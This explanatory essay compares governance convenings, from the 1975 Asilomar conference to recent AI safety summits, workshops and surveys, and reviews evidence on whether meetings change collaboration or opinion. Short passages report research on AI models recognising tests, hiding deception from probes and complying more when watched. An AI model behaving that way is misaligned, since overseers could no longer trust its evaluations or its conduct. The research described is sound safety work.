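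*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes how molecular biology's first voluntary moratorium came about. Scientists at a 1973 conference wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg. In 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium.

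The moratorium gave scientists time to meet, and from 24 to 27 February 1975, 140 of them gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California with a few lawyers and journalists. Some disliked any restriction. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale had complained at a smaller Asilomar meeting in 1973 that precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. He said scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

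The meeting reached agreement by considering each kind of experiment separately instead of asking whether the research as a whole was safe. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles it adopted: scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. According to *CRISPR as agent*, the closing statement set out four levels of physical containment. A scientist copying harmless bacterial genes would need little more than good laboratory practice, while one working with a cancer virus would need a much more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. People who disagreed about the whole field could accept this because they only had to agree on the level for each kind of experiment. The organisers wrote the statement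 overnight, and nearly everyone voted for it on the last morning.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into guidelines for the research it funded. This gave the agreement force, because a university laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants.

The organisers had kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told participants to leave aside the genetic engineering of humans and biological warfare. Berg later attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He may well be right, since 140 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human beings in four days. But the excluded questions remained. States had already addressed biological warfare in the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall,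 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it. The panel let the work resume under somewhat stricter rules. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local regulation around Boston made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there rather than holding it back. If so, the scientists had overestimated the risk of involving outsiders.

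### How much of Asilomar carries over to AI

The scientists at Asilomar included many of the people who would otherwise have done the dangerous experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of their work. In AI, a researcher who refuses to train a model can be replaced within weeks. Company boards decide what to train, states decide what to allow, and no funder has the leverage that NIH had. Asilomar also came early enough that few participants had investors to answer to. Herbert Boyer, who co-invented gene cloning, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. When several of the original organisers met again in 2000 with ethicists, lawyers and officials, they concluded that the Asilomar approach no longer suited even biology. According to Blue and Hogan, the group's reasons were that opinion had polarised, assurances about containment had not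 calmed the public over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had made self-governance less credible.

*Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, is more pessimistic. It argues that people restrain a technology successfully only if substitutes exist, the incentive to defect is weak, or regulators can control a bottleneck, and that AI meets none of these conditions. This seems too strong for the largest models, since training them takes advanced chips that very few companies can make. The argument is more convincing for models anyone can download. The article also attributes the loosening of the Asilomar rules within a decade to competition. Competition probably contributed, but by then years of experiments had caused no known disaster, and rules that match containment to estimated risk should loosen when the estimate falls.

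AI companies have borrowed the principle. Anthropic, for example, modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. But the risk is harder to estimate for AI. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that some AI models now show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, so a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

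Biologists paused, met and then agreed on rules, whereas FLI published its principles for AI in 2017 and called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models only in March 2023. By then the leading companies were selling products and competing with each other, and none of them paused.

### Puerto Rico and the 23 principles

Later AI convenings borrowed different parts of this model, and few of them aimed at rules that anyone would have to follow.

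| Convening | Who took part | Aim | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Researchers, founders of AI companies, lawyers and economists | Find useful research directions | Open letter and list of research priorities |
| Asilomar, 2017 | About 150 people from similar groups | Find shared principles | 23 principles |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Senior scientists, mainly Chinese and Western | Agree on dangers and limits | Joint statements |
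| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | More than 100 researchers and officials each time | Agree on research priorities | Two reports |
| Government summits, 2023 to 2026 | Governments and AI companies | Negotiate commitments | Declarations, company pledges and a scientific report |
| Alignment Workshops, most recently Seoul 2026 | 200 to 300 researchers | Share results | Talks |
| New York pilot, October 2025 | At most ten safety specialists | Try out ways for companies to coordinate | Advice for a larger series |

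The Puerto Rico conference had a modest aim, and it quickly led to research funding. Elon Musk, who spoke there, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research that month, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). He had already warned publicly about AI, so the conference may only have shown him where to give the money. Two years later, grant recipients presented their work in a two-day workshop before FLI's next conference (Conn, *Beneficial AI 2017*, 2017).

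The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar to find out whether people in the field shared a vision for AI. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles and surveyed the participants about it before they arrived. At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list, improving some principles, adding others and sometimes writing competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked everyone about each version and kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23 principles.

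This threshold is demanding, since 16 opponents among 150 voters are enough to remove a principle. At least 16 people will easily be found to oppose a proposal that would limit anybody's freedom or cost them money, but almost nobody will oppose "AI should benefit everyone". The rule therefore favours vague wording, even if nobody intends it, and because the published list leaves out the rejected principles, readers can't see from it where people disagreed.

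One of the adopted principles is to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. Two researchers who signed the principles interpreted this one in nearly opposite ways. Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to prepare for AI of the greatest possible capability. Dan Weld agreed with the literal wording but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Blue and Hogan find similar problems elsewhere in the list. For instance, the principle on privacy gives people control over data they generate but doesn't mention data others collect about them.

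FLI presented the comments from signatories as a way to start a discussion, and vague wording does little harm there. The conference may also have mattered more than its text. Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes" but thought the event made it respectable to work on AI safety. One speaker described a young researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. The blog said the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued such research, though in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". The appearance of agreement is enough to break a taboo, but a company deciding whether to delay a model would need to know what the others had really agreed to. The 1975 statement was more specific because scientists had to use it to decide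 which experiments they could run.

Blue and Hogan also object to how participants were chosen. They argue that invitation-only meetings let the people who build a technology, and stand to profit from it, decide which of its problems deserve attention, leaving everyone else to react. Some specialists felt excluded too. Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that he and two colleagues would have argued for a stronger principle on transparency if FLI had invited them. Their three votes were unlikely to lift a controversial principle above 90% support, but their arguments might have persuaded enough other participants. Most participants were American or European, and they realised during the discussions that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

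The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replies in its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) that meetings of experts from industry and academia around the world can greatly improve common understanding. FLI also opened the principles to online discussion and collected 5,720 signatures, according to the same source. But the public could only endorse or criticise a text that the guests had already settled. Berg's defence of a narrow meeting is better, because experts are the right people to decide how to seal a laboratory. But it doesn't justify letting them decide alone how to share the wealth from AI, which is one of the subjects the 23 principles cover.

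### Agreement among scientists from rival countries

The International Dialogues on AI Safety were started partly to address the lack of Chinese contacts. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, has organised these small meetings since October 2023, and scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin lead them. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to set red lines that others could verify.

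These statements are much more specific than the principles of 2017. A small group can go into detail, and its members sign for themselves, so they don't have to clear the wording with a ministry. Most had also accepted the invitation because they already worried about catastrophic risks. Their agreement shows that this worry exists on both sides of the Pacific, but it is weak evidence of what either government would accept.

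Singapore's government convened a larger group on a less divisive question. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight researchers drafted a survey of AI safety research problems from existing lists and sent it to all the participants before they met on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, and the writers revised the text several times after written and in-person comments. Many participants used the same terms in incompatible ways, so the writers added a glossary that explained only how the document used each term, without claiming that its definitions were the best. This let people who disagree about what AGI is discuss how to make it safe.

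The organisers focused on research priorities because rivals have the least to lose by agreeing on them. Tegmark and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because an accident to either company's aircraft frightens passengers away from both. Some AI research is similar. A better way to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon gives its inventor little commercial advantage, and no company or country wants a biological attack.

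A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 updated the document. Casper and Mindermann list contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in their individual capacities. The writers added a section on how society can withstand misuse and accidents, because incidents over the previous year had shown that prevention often fails. They also added a companion report on AI agents and made the agenda more specific. For example, they want developers of models that anyone can download to test, before release, what those models could do if someone deliberately retrained them to cause harm.

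Neither document reports a vote, so readers have to trust the writers' judgement of what counted as broad consensus. The second drew on more people, though. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub ran a preparatory workshop, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, where they also welcomed people who had never read the first version and asked them what the next one should emphasise. This answers the objection about guest lists better than FLI's online discussion did, because people could comment before the text was final, although the invitation was still for people who already worked in AI.

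Participants reached this agreement by limiting its scope, and both documents exclude policy research. Yet Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On AI-generated sexual images of children, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. So on some of the most pressing harms, the participants agreed on a research agenda but did not address the harder question of who would make companies act on what researchers already knew.

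### The government summits

Governments can oblige companies to act, and the AI summits brought many governments together. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand, as they usually do for summits, and it obliged nobody to do anything specific. The summit also led to a series of scientific reports. More than 100 experts worked on the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Much of the material in the Singapore documents came from this series.

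The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more definite promise, perhaps because it came from the companies that build the models. Sixteen of them pledged to publish frameworks setting the thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company has a great deal of freedom because it sets its own thresholds.

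Later summits had broader agendas. The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 gave much more attention to jobs, energy and access to AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 concentrated on access and economic development. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed its declaration, but the commitments were voluntary.

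The wider participation partly addressed the complaint that rich countries and large companies were deciding AI's future by themselves. Catastrophic risk also got less attention than at Bletchley. This may be because more of the people invited had more urgent problems, though a new American government with little interest in AI safety had also taken office three weeks before the Paris summit.

### Workshops for researchers and rival laboratories

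The Alignment Workshops are held to share results, so participants don't need to agree on wording. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, holds them alongside major machine-learning conferences that many of the people it wants already attend. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a two-day meeting of more than 300 researchers, whose talks are available online. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) covers a one-day follow-up on 6 July 2026 with nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations.

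The talks in Seoul mainly addressed uncertainty about what works. Noam Brown of OpenAI explained that his company's GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on a cybersecurity test, barely above its predecessor's 79%, although it was far more capable in use. The scores were close because the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered, and the difference was obvious once researchers compared the two at equal thinking times. Anyone who tests models for danger, including OpenAI's competitors, can use this lesson.

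Researchers can train a *probe* to detect signs of deception inside a model, then penalise the model whenever the probe finds some. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI reported that heavier penalties mostly taught models to hide their deception, though at some settings the method made them more honest. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan, who studied models' behaviour, found that they followed their instructions more closely the higher their estimate of the chance that someone was watching. Together, the two talks give developers good reason not to rely on either kind of check alone.

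Speakers at open talks can present only what their employers allow. At the Seoul workshop, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, said that outsiders don't know how far AI companies have automated their own research, though some of the company employees there presumably did know.

AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) announced a pilot event in New York on 13 October 2025 to discuss what AI companies could do together. The organisers limited it to ten people, applied the Chatham House Rule and asked guests to discuss methods without revealing company secrets. They invited safety researchers from the leading AI companies, along with independent researchers and evaluators. They scheduled half an hour on what makes coordination between laboratories work, then 45 minutes on how to define red lines for AI and check whether anyone had crossed them.

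Guests did not speak for their employers. This probably made it easier for them to attend, and for their companies to let them, since rivals who agree on when to release products may break competition law. It also meant that guests could not make commitments for their companies, but they could still work out what a commitment would have to contain, such as which test result should make a company stop training a model and who would be allowed to see the result.

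## Evidence that meetings change collaboration and opinion

Organisers usually hope that attendees will work together afterwards or change their minds. Some of the collaborations that follow a meeting would have happened anyway, because people who go to the same event tend to share interests and friends. Measuring a meeting's effect therefore requires comparing attendees with similar people who did not attend. Few organisers of AI events have tried to do this, so the best evidence comes from political science and medicine.

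### A conference that a hurricane cancelled

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme, listing about 4,200 people, had already come out, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, could tell who would have been there.

For comparison they used the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar event held every April, which had gone ahead as usual. They collected the names of 17,467 people from both meetings' programmes for 2009 to 2012 and looked for papers that two participants in the same meeting later wrote together. To exclude work already under way, they ignored pairs who had presented a joint paper at the meeting and counted only working papers that appeared at least a year later and journal articles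 that appeared more than two years later. They then subtracted the change in collaboration among the Midwest participants from the change among the people who missed New Orleans, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally that year.

Across all eight meetings, 15.6% of participants went on to write with another participant. The cancellation lowered this by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.9), or about 16% of the usual rate, though the true loss could plausibly be between 0.7 and 4.1 points. By a simple count, the cancellation prevented 76 collaborations, out of almost nine million possible pairs. It reduced collaboration between people from different institutions, but apparently not between colleagues at the same university. When people on the cancelled programme did publish together, their articles appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a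 list of 149.

But Campos and colleagues found no detectable change in the total number of papers people published. Their estimates weakly suggest that those who missed the conference found other co-authors instead. If so, the conference mainly changed whom people worked with, and perhaps how well suited they were to each other. An organiser who counts every new collaboration as a gain would then overstate the benefit, because some of them replaced collaborations that would have formed elsewhere.

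Conferences may also help finished work get cited. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to estimate that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

Studying a conference cancelled by a hurricane can show the effect of the whole event, but not which part of it mattered. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, tested one part, the chance to talk face to face. In early 2012 Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 for projects in medical imaging, and anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three identical evenings. The experimenters randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, with four rooms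 each night. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants, including those in other rooms. People in different rooms therefore had much the same written information about each other but had missed the conversation.

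Pairs of researchers who shared a room were about 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. Of some 6,700 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied together (0.28%), compared with 33 of roughly 20,000 pairs in different rooms (0.16%). At the different-room rate, about eleven of the 19 would have applied together anyway, so three evenings with 402 researchers produced something like eight extra pairs.

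The estimate is shaky because the numbers are so small. Boudreau and colleagues report a range of 4% to 112% for the increase, but in their main table it is significant only at the 10% level, which would normally mean that the range includes zero. Reviewers also scored the applications from same-room pairs no higher than the others. The experiment supports the claim that a short conversation can start a collaboration, but doesn't establish whether the collaboration is any good.

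The effect came almost entirely from pairs who worked on the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues studied a similar question among 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical symposium, using electronic badges to record who talked to whom. According to the team's summary, scientists learned from each other and collaborated best when they had some interests in common, but could see each other as competitors when they worked in the same field. The two findings are consistent if the most useful stranger to meet is someone with the same problem and a different speciality. At an AI safety meeting, such a pair might be an expert in reading a model's internal workings and someone who tests how models behave, both trying to detect deception. This also suggests that researchers from rival companies, who often share a speciality, could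 gain less from meeting than an organiser would hope.

The Harvard researchers had a grant deadline five weeks away, which gave them a stronger reason to follow up on a conversation than most retreats offer.

### What an AI safety retreat reported

The AI Safety Europe Retreat brought 67 people to Berlin for three days in 2023. About half were students and half were working, and everyone either already worked on AI safety or planned to. Participants ran the sessions themselves, and the organisers kept several slots free for one-on-one conversations. Many participants later called these conversations the most valuable part.

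*AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023), written by one of the retreat's two organisers, reports that participants made an average of 6.7 new connections each. The feedback form defined a connection as someone the participant would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as half an hour's comments on a draft. This is a better question than asking whom participants met, but it measures their willingness to ask for favours on the last day of a pleasant retreat, when most people's willingness is high.

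Wache also wrote to everyone again four months later, which few organisers do. Of the 36 who replied, 26 mentioned useful connections and seven had started research collaborations with people from the retreat. Five had applied to SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and two got into its in-person part. One person had quit a job to move into AI safety. At the end of the retreat, nine people had said they would start a project. Wache had guessed that about five would, but by her count more than nine people started one.

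Seven of the 36 people who replied to the follow-up, or 19%, had started a collaboration. If none of the 31 people who didn't reply had started one, the rate for the whole retreat would be seven out of 67, or 10%. This leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of about two, apart from the question of how many of the collaborations the retreat caused.

Wache left out projects that people said they would have started anyway, which helps, but participants may not know what they would have done without the retreat. Someone who was looking for a collaborator in April and found one in Berlin may sincerely credit the retreat, even if they would have found a different one through an online forum by June. The political scientists who missed the New Orleans meeting seem to have found other collaborators in a similar way.

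In medicine, *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (Hawk, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference a comparison group can make. The trial involved 95 early-career researchers who had applied for a five-day workshop on forming research teams. Half were randomly given a place and the rest carried on as usual. The workshops went very well by the usual standards. Participants formed 12 new teams, seven of which won pilot money from the organisers, and 77% agreed that the workshop had met its goal of starting new collaborations.

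Hawk and colleagues then counted everyone's co-authors over the 18 months before and after the workshops. The number grew about as much among people who did not attend as among those who did. The only result in the workshops' favour was that attendees reported submitting more grant applications. But this depended on counting non-respondents as having submitted none, and more of the comparison group had stopped responding. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and new teams often take years to publish. Still, an organiser who had followed only the attendees would have seen happy participants, a dozen teams and growing networks, and would have had no reason to doubt that the workshop was responsible.

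### How large a better test would have to be

Suppose that 10% of people like those in Berlin start a new research collaboration in any four months, and that a retreat raises this to 20%. The obvious test is to compare *n* people who attend with *n* similar people who don't. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard error of

√((0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / *n*) = 0.5 / √*n*.

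Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.1 equal to 2.8 × 0.5 / √*n* gives √*n* = 14, so each group needs about 200 people. A study with only 67 people in each group would detect the effect little more than a third of the time. If the retreat raised the rate from 10% to only 15%, each group would need more than 600 people.

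The test probably needs more people than this. When two participants start working together, both are counted, so their outcomes are not independent. In the worst case, the test needs nearly twice as many people.

No single retreat could test whether retreats lead to new collaborations, but several organisers together could. Wache thought that about 50 more suitable people would have applied if she had kept applications open for longer. If she had then drawn lots for the 67 places, the 50 people not chosen would have formed a comparison group at almost no cost. Four such retreats would provide a comparison group of 200. Organisers may not want to turn away certain people, but they could give those people places outright and draw lots only among the candidates they can't choose between. They would also have to ask both groups about new collaborations with anyone, not just with others in their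 group. Asking only about collaborations within each group would exaggerate the retreat's effect, because people who didn't meet there will start fewer projects with each other.

### Whether structured argument brings experts together

Changes in opinion are easier to measure than changes in collaboration, because people can write down a probability before and after a meeting. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to get experts to agree on the risk from AI by giving them time, structure and a reason to argue properly.

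*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a persuasion tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in particular risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that kept superforecasters separate from the others, then in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Individual estimates were much further apart, ranging from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

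One explanation is that a tournament covering many risks gave people too little time on AI. The institute's next project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), dealt with AI alone. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

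| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five points out of 25, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. The project had no comparison group, and AI was constantly in the news that year, so the estimates might have moved as much without it.

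The project was more successful at finding out what the two sides disagreed about. Each group could explain the other's arguments reasonably well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also didn't differ much about the next few years. The best question they found for narrowing the gap between their forecasts was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast things would happen, and the underlying disagreement was about how readily to believe an argument for something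 that has never happened before.

This result gives little reason to expect a weekend retreat to produce agreement about AI risk, since these participants had eight weeks and the organisers had designed every step to help them. Agreement is also a doubtful goal. The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts, including one on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. If the specialists had moved towards the superforecasters on that question, the two groups would have agreed more, but the specialists would have been less accurate. Accuracy on such short-term questions also didn't predict participants' views about extinction, so these results can't settle that disagreement.

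### The survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security

More often, organisers ask for their guests' opinions only once. In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that organises many such events, surveyed the people coming to its 2026 invitation-only summit for leaders in work on existential risk. Of these, 59 agreed to let it publish their answers.

The survey defined AGI as an AI system, or several together, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. It asked when this would be feasible, regardless of adoption.

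| Question | Median | Lowest and highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 5% and 95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2026 and 2040 |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2027 and 2045 |

Nearly three quarters of respondents thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2035. Several said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone, because the definition also includes physical jobs, such as barbering and building, that require robots. The question about disempowerment was less precise. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if people no longer existed in their present form but their considered preferences still shaped events. Others thought disempowerment could be permanent without being bad.

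The survey then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Support was clearest for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state; 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort, and the average was +0.78. Work on making the long-term future good, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's best-known concern, averaged −0.14. This negative score came mostly from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it earlier leaned towards more effort. When respondents could pick up to three areas for significant new money or people, they favoured advocacy, policy, pressure on companies and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked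 technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 areas.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to how the organisers had obtained the results. He said they had chosen invitees partly for already sharing a set of ideas, given them a reading list that included memos by prominent members of the same circle arguing for more work on human takeover, polled them, and then announced that the field's leaders agreed. He guessed that this circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also thought the question about resources was ambiguous, because some people would have asked for more of everything, while others would have assumed a fixed budget and traded one area off against another.

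The organiser accepted that the guests were selected for an event about existential risk, and that some popular memos and talks had stressed human takeover. But he said the organisers highlighted particular memos only at first, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. He said memos on the risks from *aligned* AI, which does what its owners want, did well in the voting, while some of the organisers' own choices did not. He thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data. He also had the impression that the guests disagreed widely.

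Another commenter replied that this missed the point about selection. He said several groups worry about existential risk without belonging to that circle, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the common view. An attendee thought about half of the groups he named were decently represented.

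The criticism of who was invited is right about the headline, because a survey of people who have made existential risk their career can't show what AI experts in general believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. They answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress, and the questions used definitions that were harder to meet, so the choice of invitees explains only part of the difference from 2033.

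The charge about the reading list is harder to judge. A few memos could easily have affected what people said about priorities, particularly on a question with no fixed budget, but they are less likely to have changed AGI estimates people had held for years. The organisers could partly check this by comparing answers given before and after the memos went up. Next time they could send the list to a random half of the guests before the survey and to the other half after it. They would also have to repeat the survey after the summit to learn whether the summit itself changed anyone's mind, since this one ended before the guests met.

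### How a field comes to share its opinions

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single community whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge support each other. They examine the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student might read a forum post about short timelines, get advice to work on AI safety, enter an essay competition that assumes the risk is real, and a few years later appear in a survey as an expert.

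Shared sources would explain why the summit's AGI estimates lie so close together, and they make the agreement weaker evidence, because people who learned from the same sources tend to make the same errors. However, nobody has measured how closely the respondents' errors are correlated, and a shared culture doesn't make a belief false. Climate scientists also train each other, attend the same conferences and mostly agree. Agreement counts for more the more it rests on evidence that an outsider could check. There is plenty of such evidence about the speed of recent AI progress, but very little about the chance of extinction by 2100.

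Ahmed and colleagues also point out that members of the community have spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, and carry its ideas with them. A retreat that changes nobody's probability estimates may still affect who hires whom, which a survey on the last day would not detect.

### Pugwash and influence over decades

The best-known meetings to work in this way are the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. They attended as individuals and could not commit their governments to anything, but many were government advisers. The conferences have continued since, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

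Ideas from meetings sometimes reached national leaders quickly. In 1962 scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect secret underground nuclear tests, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet soil. The United States and the Soviet Union still couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests.

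Agreement on missile defence took much longer. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through. Most of the Soviets present thought it perverse to object to defending one's own cities. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, said much the same to the Americans in 1967. Yet in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists who had heard the argument at Pugwash and similar meetings and passed it on to officials they knew.

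He has documents and interviews to support this, but he cannot show what the Soviet Union would have done without the talks. By 1972 missile defences had also proved expensive and unreliable, and the Americans had begun to build their own, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. The scientists' talks probably helped persuade Soviet leaders that a limit on defences was not a trick, but they were not enough to produce the treaty.

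Among meetings on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to the Pugwash model. The history of Pugwash suggests that their organisers shouldn't expect results from any one meeting. But the argument about missile defence took eight years to go from a conference to a treaty. Eight years after the 2026 summit is 2034, and the typical guest at that summit thought AGI would more likely than not be feasible by then.

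## Conditional scenarios and workshops on AI timelines

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it arrives soon. A *conditional scenario* fixes one assumption, such as "AGI exists by 2030", and participants work out what would follow or what someone should do about it, whether or not they believe the assumption.

Conditional scenarios are easily mistaken for forecasts. A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 25% chance that AGI exists by 2030. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a 40% chance that unemployment doubles by 2032 if AGI exists by 2030. The online forecasting platform Metaculus collects conditional forecasts in pairs. In one pair, forecasters estimate the probability that Alphabet, Google's parent company, will decline, first assuming that Bing has at least 5% of the search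 market in March 2024 and then assuming that it doesn't. The difference between their answers shows how much they would learn about Alphabet from Bing's market share.

People can write a conditional scenario without assigning it a probability. A group that spends two days reasoning from the assumption that AGI arrives in 2030 has produced no evidence that AGI will exist by then. A conditional scenario can be a *worst case*, chosen because it would do the most harm, but it can also be mild or even pleasant. Most conditional scenarios run forward from their assumption, whereas in *backcasting* people start from a future they want and work back to the steps that could lead to it.

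### When an unlikely condition is worth planning for

A hypothetical ministry is deciding whether to hire AI inspectors now in case AGI exists by 2030. If it does, the country will lose 50 units. The inspectors cost 1 unit and would avert a tenth of the loss, or 5 units. If the probability of AGI by 2030 is *p*, they avert 5*p* units on average, so hiring them is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%. An official who puts the chance at 25%, as the typical guest at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security did, should therefore hire them even though she thinks AGI probably won't exist by then.

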